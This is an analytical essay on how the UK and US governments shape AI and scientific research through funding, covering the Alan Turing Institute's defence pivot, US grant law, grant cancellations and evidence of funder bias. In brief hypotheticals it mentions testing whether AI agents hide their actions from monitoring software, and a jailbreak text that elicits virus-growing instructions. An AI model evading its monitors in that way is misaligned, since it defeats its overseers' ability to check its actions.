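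Gurr and Innes replied on 15 August that the institute would "step up" its work on defence and build closer ties with the defence and security community, including at board level. They promised to continue work on health and the environment where it could support "the government's missions and the interests of our philanthropic and private funders", according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Employees had alleged that Kyle threatened to withdraw funding if the institute did not focus on defence.

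By then the Charity Commission was assessing a complaint from whistleblowers about the institute's governance and internal culture, and by early September it had opened a regulatory compliance case, as Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reports. The case may not have concerned Kyle's letter, so it doesn't show that the regulator thought the trustees had given in to him. UKRI had also received an anonymous complaint, which it passed to the institute's own whistleblowing team because it regarded the institute as an independent legal entity.

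Innes announced her departure on 4 September. She said her work on the new strategy was concluding and it was the right time for new leadership, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). Kyle had suggested new leaders, but so had many of the staff, and there is no public evidence that he forced her out. Kendall replaced Kyle that month, and the defence policy remained in place after both changes.

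Ministers described their role in two ways. In a written answer of 18 September 2025 headed *Alan Turing Institute*, the science minister, Lord Vallance, said that the government was working closely with UKRI and the institute to deliver the secretary of state's vision. The next day he answered a question about the possible closure of the institute's public policy programme, whose two directors had left. He called the institute "an independent organisation" that was handling its restructuring internally. Both statements may be accurate, but together they let a minister take credit for the institute's direction while denying responsibility for its closures.

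In November Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in *Alan Turing Institute: Finance* (2025), described Kyle's letter as "proposing" changes, and pointed out that health and the environment were still two of the institute's three main themes. But by January 2026 the institute had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that didn't fit its new direction. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta* attributes this to Kyle's intervention. That overstates his role, because three months before the letter the chief scientist had announced a cut of similar size, which would keep only a fifth of the projects. Kyle may still have influenced which ones survived.

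UKRI published the conclusions of a midterm review over the Easter weekend of 2026. In *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, UKRI reported "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but found that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The review panel made five main recommendations:

- a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
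- clearer priorities and stronger governance
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- more engagement with stakeholders, including seats on the board
- a value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC

UKRI told the institute to produce a plan and measures of success by September 2026, for independent assessment. Most of the people who had dealt with Kyle had already left. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* reports that Gurr had left the week before the review came out to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, and that a new chief executive, George Williamson, was due in May. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money and judged the institute to be on the right trajectory.

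### Was the government correcting a weak institute or threatening a charity?

In the government's favour, the 2024 panel criticised the institute's governance and financial oversight before Kyle took office, so those criticisms cannot have been a pretext for his defence policy. Staff had lost confidence in the leadership, and managers had already concluded that 104 projects were too many. A national institute is hard to justify if it divides its effort among many subjects that universities also study. A minister who knew all this and kept funding the institute would have been failing taxpayers. As the department told Times Higher Education, the institute relies heavily on public money, so it is fair for the government to have some input on its future (*UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025).

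The case against the government is that poor management doesn't justify changing what an institute studies. Only the first of UKRI's five recommendations imposes a subject, and the other four would suit an institute that studied only climate models. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs the parliamentary group on AI, told Times Higher Education that a defence focus wasn't "inherently problematic", but that using it as cover for a broader institutional failure was a problem. The government could have insisted on proper accounts, outside scrutiny and fewer projects, and let the trustees choose which projects to keep.

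The 2017 Act supports the government on substance, because ministers may set broad purposes for UKRI's money and defence is one. Even if they had directed UKRI to fund only defence research at the Turing, they would not have been choosing between individual proposals in the ordinary sense.

The route ministers took is harder to defend. A formal direction to UKRI would have obliged Kyle to consider the Haldane principle and any advice from UKRI on how to allocate its funding. A letter to a charity's chair triggered neither duty, though it may have had much the same effect, because the chair knew where most of the income came from. The letter did at least become public, whereas the Act does not require ministers to publish a direction.

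The order of events also matters, because the Haldane principle, as the Act defines it, puts the evaluation before the decision. In 2024 experts evaluated the institute, and the government backed it to work on health, the environment and defence. Fifteen months later the minister, Kyle, chose defence, and the review that recommended a defence mission came after his letter. The review panel may have reached its view on the merits, but it was judging "strategic alignment" when everyone involved knew which strategy the government wanted. Its agreement with Kyle is therefore weak evidence that he was right. However, he left the five-year award in place and proposed to look again at longer-term funding later, so he did not take the final funding decision before the evaluation.

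For the same reason, the "positive progress" of November 2026 is ambiguous. It is good news under either interpretation if it means that the institute can now account for its money and has outside scientists checking its work. But if value for money includes doing more of what the government asked for, some of the progress is just the institute complying.

Under charity law, the issue is whether the trustees made up their own minds. Some evidence suggests that they did. They were already narrowing the programme, and they kept three themes when Kyle wanted one priority. They also argued in their reply that the institute should do work that universities and industry cannot or would not do, which is a reason connected with a research charity's purposes. Other evidence suggests that they may not have. They defended health and environmental research by citing the interests of the government and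 other funders, although their duty is to the charity's purposes. People at a staff meeting also reported that Gurr and other leaders said the institute had to focus on the government's priorities, and that digital society and policy did not interest ministers. Board minutes would be better evidence than this account. A breach of duty is possible, but the public evidence does not establish one.

The reported remark about policy research is the most worrying detail in the case. Research on how government should regulate or use AI may embarrass ministers, and a minister who stops paying for that subject never has to object to a particular report. A government's preference for defence over health is less worrying, because other funders can pay for health research. Clement-Jones wanted the Turing to give "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI, but an institute that depends on ministers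 for its income will struggle to do so if they can discourage the whole subject. Control over broad purpose is normally the least harmful kind, but here it can achieve much of what control over findings would.

Relying less on the state, as Kyle requested, would help with this if other funders came forward, and would also weaken the department's argument for having a say. Under the 2017 Act, UKRI should already avoid discouraging the organisations it funds from seeking money elsewhere. But replacement funding may create conflicts of interest. In January 2026 the government announced that Meta, which develops AI models, was putting $1 million into a Turing fellowship programme for public-sector AI. The sum is small compared with £20 million a year, but an institute that replaced most of its state funding with money from AI developers would find it difficult to evaluate them.

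Existing law allows a fairer way to redirect an institute. The government could enforce the governance conditions at once, since they don't depend on the subject of the research. It could then announce, through a published direction to UKRI, that the next five-year award would pay for defence research, and let the trustees decide whether to bid for it. Ministers would get the research they wanted, and trustees would have several years to find other money for the rest. The defence research would start later, however, which may be a serious problem if the security need is as urgent as Kyle believed. In that case the government could offer extra money for defence work immediately and leave the existing programme unchanged until the current award ran out.

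### The AI Security Institute

No comparable rules limit ministers' control of the AI Security Institute. It has no trustees, so charity law does not protect its judgement, and the department runs it directly, so the statutory duty to consider the Haldane principle does not apply. The secretary of state can in principle decide matters at all six levels, including whether to publish a report. In practice, good sense and the prospect of embarrassment restrain ministers, who would be foolish to dictate test methods to the institute's technical staff.

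Ministers answer to Parliament for the AI Security Institute, and in a 2025 letter about its work Kyle promised to keep both Houses informed. Responsibility is clearer than it is for the Turing, because no minister can tell Parliament that the AI Security Institute is an independent organisation handling its own affairs. But ministers had to put pressure on the Turing by letter, which led to a public reply and several parliamentary questions. A minister can tell the AI Security Institute to drop a topic from within the department, and the instruction may leave no public trace.

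Its budget has grown under this arrangement. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, the government's 2026 Budget gave it another £120 million, as part of more than £415 million for AI security that also covers a biosecurity initiative with model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, had asked for more money for the institute. This funding depends on political favour, and a later minister can withdraw it without showing that the work was poor.

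One proposed remedy is for Parliament to give the institute a statutory footing by defining it in an Act. In November 2024 Kyle said he planned to legislate to make it an arm's-length body, which would operate at some distance from ministers, but it has remained part of the department. Such a law would not by itself make the institute independent, and much would depend on its clauses. UKRI has a statutory footing, yet it must still obey ministers' directions about how it spends the money they give it. Parliament could give the institute a board with fixed terms of office, let that board decide when to publish, and confine ministers to setting broad priorities in public. It could also ban interference with individual tests by adapting the rule that already protects Research England's university funding.

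Ministers would have two reasonable objections to complete separation. The first is that some of the institute's findings could help an attacker, but a narrow power to withhold dangerous details would meet this objection. The second is that national security decisions belong to people whom voters can remove. This supports ministerial control over how the government responds to a finding, but not over the finding itself.

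The AI Security Institute voluntarily gives up some control when it funds outsiders through its Alignment Project. It has set the broad purpose but lets its expert advisers lead the project. The 2017 Act encourages a similar division of labour at UKRI, but doesn't require it of a department spending its own money. Expert selection protects applicants from a minister who wants to pick the winners. It doesn't protect them if the department later dislikes their results, because their right to publish depends on the grant agreement.

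## How far may the US government direct research that it funds?

In the United States, the main limits on the government as a funder come from the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Researchers can ask a court to strike down a grant condition they object to. The UK's Haldane principle gives researchers no comparable right, because ministers need only consider it. But the First Amendment protects what researchers publish far better than it protects their choice of topic or their chance of another grant. It also binds only the government, so a foundation or an AI company may impose conditions that a federal agency could not.

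### Grants, cooperative agreements and contracts

The U.S. Code requires a federal agency to use a grant when its main aim is to support a public purpose and it does not expect "substantial involvement" in the work. If it does expect to be substantially involved, it must use a cooperative agreement. An agency that is mainly buying something for its own direct benefit or use must use a procurement contract.

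Suppose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement standards, wants to know whether AI agents can hide their actions from monitoring software. Under a grant, NIST would choose a proposal, read the progress reports and leave the tests to the evaluator. Under a cooperative agreement, NIST's scientists could help design the tests. Under a contract, NIST could specify the models, the number of test runs and the deadline, and refuse to pay for work that did not meet those terms.

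These categories mostly concern control over method. Substantial involvement gives an agency a reason to take part in the research, but the agreement must still specify what the agency will do. The statute mentions no power to suppress findings. An agency also cannot avoid the First Amendment by choosing a different type of agreement. The best-known ruling on a funder's control over scientific publication concerned a contract.

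### Which conditions on speech are constitutional?

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court distinguished conditions on a funded programme from conditions on the recipient itself, which would stop it from speaking even outside that programme. The government paid for family-planning clinics through a programme called Title X, and a regulation prohibited health professionals in the funded projects from discussing abortion with patients. The Court upheld the regulation, reasoning that the government may insist that public money be used for the purposes Congress authorised, and that an organisation with a Title X grant could still provide abortions and campaign for abortion rights through separate programmes. Greene (1991) explains the distinction at length in *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan*.

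Four months later Harold Greene, a federal trial judge, had to apply *Rust* to a research contract. NIH had chosen Stanford University for a five-year project on an artificial heart, worth about $1.5 million. The contract required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the government's contracting officer objected, the researchers could file a claim, which the same officer had another 60 days to decide. Stanford refused the clause, so NIH gave the contract to St. Louis University, which apparently had no objection.

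Greene ruled for Stanford on two grounds. First, staff at a Title X clinic could discuss abortion elsewhere, but the Stanford researchers could not discuss their preliminary findings anywhere, even on their own time or with private money. Second, the clause was too vague for a university, where the Supreme Court had recognised in *Rust* that free expression needs special protection. The clause let the officer block findings that might have "adverse effects" on the agency, and Greene asked whether that included harm to the agency's reputation. Given this vagueness, a careful researcher would publish nothing without approval. He ordered the government to give Stanford the contract without the clause.

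Greene's ruling helps evaluators, but it has weaknesses as a precedent. It comes from a trial court, so other judges need not follow it. His first ground is also debatable. Clinic staff could say the same things about abortion outside work, but Stanford's findings existed only because the government had paid for the research, so another judge might treat all discussion of them as part of the funded programme. The second ground depends on Stanford being a university, although Greene also referred to "others engaged in legitimate research", which might help a nonprofit such as METR. Stanford did not object to the parts of the clause that protected patients' personal information and trade secrets, so the ruling does not affect such restrictions.

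The Supreme Court returned to the problem in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to organisations fighting HIV/AIDS abroad on two conditions. They could not spend it on promoting prostitution or sex trafficking, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing both. They did not contest the first condition, but some feared that the second would make it harder to work with prostitutes on preventing HIV and would force them to censor what they said at privately funded conferences.

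The Court struck down the policy requirement by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government may set conditions that define what its programme pays for, but may not use the money to control speech outside the programme. He reasoned that an organisation cannot profess a belief to get federal money and then disown it when spending its own. Roberts conceded that the line is hard to draw, because the government can always try to describe a condition as part of the programme. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the government was simply choosing partners who shared its aims. Choosing partners this way is reasonable for an agency recruiting people to deliver its policy, but less so for one that wants an independent test of an AI model, because requiring testers to share its opinions would undermine the test.

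The same organisations returned to the Court in 2020 because the government still applied the policy requirement to the foreign affiliates through which some of them worked. This time they lost, by five votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and that a separately incorporated affiliate does not acquire those rights from its American partner. Justice Stephen Breyer objected that audiences would attribute the affiliate's statements to the American organisation, whose own message would suffer. An American evaluator with a legally separate office in London therefore has less protection for what that office publishes.

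### A grant that forbids publishing on AI bias

Suppose NIST gives an American nonprofit $2 million to test whether AI models can help with cyberattacks, on condition that it publishes nothing on AI bias. A foundation is already paying the nonprofit to study bias in hiring software. The condition would almost certainly be unconstitutional under the 2013 decision, because it would stop the nonprofit from publishing that study, which has nothing to do with NIST's programme. A court would be more likely to uphold some narrower conditions.

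| What NIST does | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids spending the grant on bias research | Lawful | This defines what the programme pays for, as in *Rust* |
| Forbids the project's reports from mentioning bias that the cyber tests reveal | Uncertain | *Rust* helps NIST, while the Stanford ruling helps the evaluator |
| Requires the nonprofit to declare that AI bias is not a serious problem | Unlawful | The 2013 decision forbids making a recipient adopt the government's belief |
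| Forbids the nonprofit's separate foreign affiliate from publishing on bias | Probably lawful | The affiliate has no First Amendment rights abroad, according to the 2020 decision |

The outcome is uncertain in the case most likely to arise. Suppose an evaluator's tests show that a model gives worse security advice to people who write in Spanish. NIST could argue that it paid for research on cyberattacks and may leave other subjects out of the report. But the finding is also about cybersecurity, and a reader who never saw it would think the model safer than it is. The evaluator would have a stronger case against a funding condition that barred it from discussing the finding anywhere than against NIST's leaving the finding out of a government report.

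### Directive 189 and dangerous findings

Since 1985 the US government has had a policy on keeping federally funded research secret for national security. President Ronald Reagan adopted it in National Security Decision Directive 189, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was benefiting from American science. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict.

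Under the directive, if national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government must classify it. Agencies may not restrict how researchers carry out or report unclassified work, even if officials consider it sensitive, unless a statute allows the restriction. Agencies should consider classification before they make an award, so that a university knows what it is accepting, and review the work periodically afterwards. A later president could revoke the directive because it is a presidential policy, not a statute.

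AI research can produce findings that suit neither open publication nor classification. Suppose a federally funded university team discovers a short piece of text that makes most commercial models give accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus. If the team publishes the text, attackers can use it the same day. If the government classifies it, few of the engineers who could fix the models will have permission to see it, and foreign members of the team may lose access to their own work. It would be better to delay publication for a few weeks while developers fix the models, and then publish the method without the text.

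The directive lets the team choose such a delay, but without a statute an agency cannot impose one on unclassified fundamental research. Biologists faced a similar problem in 2011, when two NIH-funded teams made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets through the air. A federal advisory board recommended publishing the papers without the details of the method, but it could not require this because the research was unclassified. The scientists and journals waited, the board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in 2012. The delay worked because the scientists and journals agreed to it, and a funder cannot count on such agreement.

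Some AI evaluations may also fall outside the directive's definition of fundamental research. An evaluator that tests an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement does not expect to publish everything, so an agency could argue that the work does not qualify. A university that agrees to restrictions on publication may also lose an exemption from export controls, and then need a licence to share some technical information with a foreign colleague. It may still be worth giving the agency a right to delay publication of dangerous details. The Stanford ruling suggests that such a right should name the kinds of information it covers and leave the decision to somebody who understands the science.

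### The 2025 order on federal grantmaking

In August 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14332, which changes how agencies choose recipients and end awards. It covers grants and cooperative agreements in which the agency has discretion over who gets the money, but not procurement contracts. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), requires political appointees to approve announcements of new funding and to review awards before agencies issue them. Where applicable, an award must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

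Agencies may still use peer review, but only as advice. Appointees must use their own judgement and may not "routinely defer" to other people's recommendations. At least one expert in the field must review each scientific grant, though that expert may be an agency official. An appointee can therefore overrule the reviewers of an individual proposal more freely than a British minister can under the 2017 Act.

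After an award begins, an appointee must review it every year for "substantial progress" and consistency with agency priorities. The order also instructs agencies to allow termination for convenience in all future discretionary grants, with limited exceptions, and to add that term to existing grants as far as the law permits. A grant could then be ended because the agency's priorities had changed, even if the recipient had done everything it promised. Where practicable, recipients must explain each withdrawal of grant money in writing and get the agency's approval. An agency could therefore put pressure on an evaluator by approving payments slowly, without ending the grant.

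The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Grant Slam* (2025), reads the termination provisions as effectively an admission that most existing agreements did not let the government end grants on these grounds. A federal regulation already mentioned ending an award that no longer served "program goals or agency priorities", but the government had to ask agencies, in the order, whether their standard terms included that provision. Whether an agency can end a grant for convenience therefore depends on that grant's terms.

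The case for the order is serious. Voters can remove a president, unlike a peer reviewer, and the order cites real problems, including duplicated funding, falsified data and results that other scientists cannot reproduce. It also calls for clear measures of success and a mix of quick results and longer-term breakthroughs. An appointee who approves a new programme on cyber risks is setting its broad purpose, which is a proper job for an elected government.

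The case is much weaker for individual grants. David Skorton, who heads the Association of American Medical Colleges, said the order "opens the door for politics to override science", according to Thompson Grants' *Sneak Preview*. Most appointees will know less than the reviewers about whether a test works, but will know which results could embarrass the administration. The annual review may also discourage slow projects, since the difference between Howard Hughes scientists and prize winners took four or five years to appear. The conduct rules and coordination that the order also calls for could deal with fraud and duplication without an appointee reviewing each grant every year.

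### What happened when agencies cancelled research grants?

The administration had begun cancelling grants months before it issued this order. In June 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts declared hundreds of NIH terminations "void and illegal" and ordered NIH to restore some of the funding, as Waldman (2025) reports in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*. In August the Supreme Court let the cancellations stand for the time being, because disputes over the money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. But it left in place the ruling against the NIH guidance behind the cancellations.

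The two kinds of court offer different remedies. A district court can strike down an unlawful policy. Feldesman's *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* explains that the Court of Federal Claims can award damages for a broken agreement but ordinarily cannot restore a grant. An evaluator that wins damages two years after losing its grant may already have lost its staff and its access to the model it was testing.

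Later decisions followed much the same division, so grantees can win a challenge to a policy and still not receive the money. In January 2026 the appeals court for Massachusetts and nearby states confirmed that researchers can challenge an agency-wide policy in a district court even if the result affects grant payments, according to Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026). In August another appeals court blocked a mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants but held that it could not force agencies to pay the grants out, according to Guillén's *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (2026).

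Researchers at the University of California had more success relying on the First Amendment. The administration had cancelled more than $900 million of their grants between January and July 2025, according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies on UC* (2026). Agencies searched grant applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". The researchers' lawyers said the searches flagged a study of how leaf diversity affects aquatic insects.

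Six researchers sued, and a district judge ordered several agencies to restore the grants while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the order in May 2026. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, the court held that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by ending individual grants within existing programmes because of the viewpoints they thought the researchers held. It distinguished this from choosing which programmes to fund. In November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, which by then concerned about $59 million in grants from two agencies.

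The government argued that it may promote its favoured viewpoints by giving money to private organisations, and that the ruling would "hamstring every future administration", according to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End 'DEI' Grants*. The concern has some force, because the disputed grants run as late as November 2029, and voters may reasonably expect a new president to be able to change what the government pays for. But the Ninth Circuit left the government free to decline to fund a programme at all, though not to search an existing programme for people whose opinions it disliked.

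The Supreme Court's refusal does not mean it agreed with the Ninth Circuit, and courts outside that circuit need not follow the ruling. In October 2026 the government asked the First Circuit to overturn an order restoring nearly $2.7 billion in research grants to Harvard University. Its lawyer argued that "there's no First Amendment right to money" and that Harvard's rights came only from its contracts (The Harvard Crimson, *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts*, 2026). If judges accept that argument, researchers who lose grants because of their views will have to sue for damages in the Court of Federal Claims, which ordinarily cannot restore the grant itself.

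These disputes began before the August 2025 order, so they do not settle what happens when an agreement expressly allows termination for convenience. Such a clause would weaken a claim that the government broke the agreement, but it should not defeat a claim under the First Amendment. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish haulier in Kansas said a county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect a contractor from such retaliation even when the government may end the contract at will.

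Retaliation may be much harder to prove in future. Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts* reports that agencies in the California case confirmed in court documents that they had cut grants that expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints the administration disfavoured. A more careful agency would write only that its priorities had changed. An evaluator that had just published an embarrassing report might suspect retaliation, but it would need emails, a pattern of similar cancellations or other evidence to persuade a judge.

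### The AI consortium's membership agreement

A government can also direct researchers without paying them. NIST set up a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations alongside the US AI Safety Institute to develop ways of measuring AI systems. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of them and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". A month later, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the administration's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

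NIST's public documents support the *Wired* report about the missing terms. In its 2023 invitation to join the consortium, NIST listed AI safety, responsible AI, AI fairness and AI red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) among the kinds of expertise it wanted. None of these is on the list that NIST updated in October 2026, which uses "super intelligence" in place of "AI" and includes expertise in the governance and security vulnerabilities of super intelligence. Because this list appeared more than a year after the *Wired* report, it confirms the direction of the change but not the exact wording of the 2025 agreement.

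The consortium involved no grant money. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, which is different from a cooperative agreement despite the similar name. Under a research and development agreement of this kind, federal law allows a government laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a joint project but not to give money to its outside partners. Members contribute expertise, data, models and other help to NIST. A member that disliked the new priorities could leave without losing a grant, but it would lose its chance to influence the methods that NIST develops.

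The consortium still does safety research. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus towards innovation and adoption, but also announced that it was restarting a group on chemical and biological security. Another group works on false information, leaks of sensitive data and AI systems' susceptibility to attack. The work has therefore changed less than the vocabulary, though an organisation that specialises in fairness has less reason to apply.

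For an independent evaluator, the limits on public statements are more worrying. In 2026, existing members had to sign a further amendment that lets them describe the consortium only in fixed wording from NIST. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says that the agency will take "appropriate action" against members who say more, and that members who plan to publish an opinion article should send NIST the draft for clearance. NIST has a good reason to stop companies from advertising its endorsement, and the fixed wording states that NIST does not endorse products. But a member that wanted to warn the public that the consortium was neglecting a serious risk would apparently need NIST's permission too.

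The First Amendment may apply even though NIST doesn't pay the members, because courts have also applied the rule against unconstitutional conditions to benefits other than money. NIST could reply that an organisation can avoid the restriction by leaving the consortium, but Stanford could also have avoided the NIH clause by turning down the contract. A ban on false claims of endorsement would protect NIST without silencing criticism. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so outsiders who want to know whether the consortium has dropped a line of research can ask few people other than its members.

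## Does the source of the money change what is studied and found?

A funder can obey every law on grant conditions and still influence research by choosing whom to fund. Researchers may reach conclusions they would not have reached with another funder's support, or study the topics their funder cares about. Funding can also determine which organisations survive. Even if no researcher changes anything, those who already think like the funder can grow while others run out of money.

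Each of these routes needs its own kind of evidence, and each is easy to confuse with something innocent.

| Route | Evidence that would show it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Teams with different funders test the same model and reach different verdicts | The funder paid for tests of models that really were safer |
| Topics | Scientists who win a grant change subject, while equally good applicants who miss it do not | The grant attracted people who already wanted to study the subject |
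| Survival | A record of every organisation that sought money, including those that closed, shows that likely findings affected their chances | The organisations that closed did poor work |

Research on AI evaluation has barely begun to look for evidence of this kind, so most of what we know comes from other fields.

### Results: what medicine shows

Medicine has the most evidence on whether funding affects results, because most clinical trial reports name their sponsors. Lundh and colleagues reviewed this evidence in 2017 for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, their review included 75 studies, which compared more than 8,000 trials.

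The review gives its findings as risk ratios, which here means the share of industry-sponsored studies with a favourable outcome divided by the share of other studies with one. The ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) for results on whether a treatment worked, and 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) for the researchers' overall conclusions. If 60 out of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies did too. An earlier edition, which *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises, also found that industry-sponsored studies were less likely to report harms, but the estimate for harms in the 2017 edition was too imprecise to support that.

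These ratios do not prove that money changed anybody's conclusions. Companies may, innocently, pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising. But they may also compare their drug with a weak rival treatment or leave disappointing trials unpublished, and either practice would bias the evidence even if every published trial were accurate. Checking each trial's methods might not reveal the bias. Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard measures of quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

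Comparing studies of the same question can rule out the possibility that sponsors get favourable results by backing better products. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* does this for reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 that had no industry sponsor or did not disclose their funding. Similar shares of the two groups had a high risk of bias, at three of four and 20 of 23. The industry could still have hired reviewers who already thought well of sweeteners. And with only four sponsored reviews, one fewer favourable result would have cut the favourable share from 75% to 50%.

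Whether industry funds all or only part of a trial also seems to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) found that, among 409 heavily cited trials with industry funding, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded entirely by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders. A second funder may restrain the first, or companies may prefer to share the cost of trials that look less likely to succeed.

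An AI company could bias the evidence in similar ways, by submitting its most cautious model for testing or by asking for a comparison with a much weaker one. We cannot infer the size or even the direction of the effect from the medical figures. A drug company wants evidence that its drug works, but a foundation that fears loss of control over AI may be more interested in an alarming result than a reassuring one. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, provides better evidence than any of these comparisons that the method of payment itself matters.

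### Topics: what it costs to move a scientist

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined how scientists responded when the NIH offered money for research on chosen subjects, and found that it takes a substantial amount to get them to work on even marginally different topics. According to the abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a shift of one standard deviation, which Myers called "a qualitatively small difference", required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract does not repeat that figure, so it is best treated as a rough indication. The American Economic Association notes that a programme's similarity to a scientist's earlier work influenced the decision to apply much more than the amount of money on offer.

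Myers also studied how winning a targeted grant affects scientists. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he describes comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. This removes much of the problem that winners may be better scientists or more interested in the subject. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the programme, but both effects faded after four to five years.

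Myers concludes that the extra cost of targeted funding may be more than offset, because more productive scientists pursue these grants. This gives some support to a foundation that sets the topic itself because it believes nobody is studying how AI agents hide their actions.

The foundation will usually spend less by funding a team that already studies the subject than by paying another team to switch to it. Funding can therefore change what a field studies even if very few of its researchers change topic. Myers's results may also understate how easily a funder can redirect a small nonprofit. A university scientist who dislikes one NIH programme can apply to another, but an evaluator with a single large donor may have no other source of funding and might change direction for far less than $1 million a year.

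Social media research is a closer parallel to AI evaluation because its researchers also depend on companies for data and access. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records to see whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from, collaborated with or worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, and they checked every funding and employment tie by hand. An article counted as having a tie if at least one author had such a link within the journal's disclosure period, which is three to five years.

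By this measure 49% of the articles had a tie, but a reader could have found one in only 20% of them. Of the 227 articles that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. About a third of the articles with an academic editor were handled by an editor with a recent link to one of the companies, and none of the published articles disclosed that link.

The true figures may be higher. When Bak-Coleman and his co-authors compared editors' CVs with public records, the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. However, only 21% of individual authors had a tie, so the 49% does not mean that half of the field depends on industry. If we picked three authors at random from such a group, there would be a 51% chance that at least one had a tie, so many articles can have one even when most researchers don't. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of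 the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration, and authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had some.

Ties were unusually common in research on why people share false information and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms, which is more likely to expose harms that the companies cause. The group of articles on false information was nearly twice as large, although each article in it earned about half as many academic citations. We would expect this pattern if companies were steering attention away from their products and towards their users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't establish this, because the companies may have supported people who were already studying false information. Even critics may have trouble avoiding ties in this field. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose that two of them belong to a University of Washington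 centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft, one of the four companies in the study.

### Survival: how selection can mislead when everyone is honest

If companies did choose researchers who already suited them, the published record could be biased even if all the work were honest. For example, ten AI evaluators might each test ten models a year. Five use demanding tests, which find a serious problem in 60% of models, and five use gentler tests, which find one in 20%. Together they report problems in 40 of 100 tests. If funders who prefer the gentler tests doubled those five evaluators' budgets, letting them run twice as many tests, and two of the demanding evaluators lost their funding and closed, the remaining three would find problems in 18 of 30 tests and the gentler five in 20 of 100. The reported rate would fall from 40% to 29%, although the models were no safer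 and no evaluator had changed its methods. Funders who preferred demanding tests could raise the rate in the same way.

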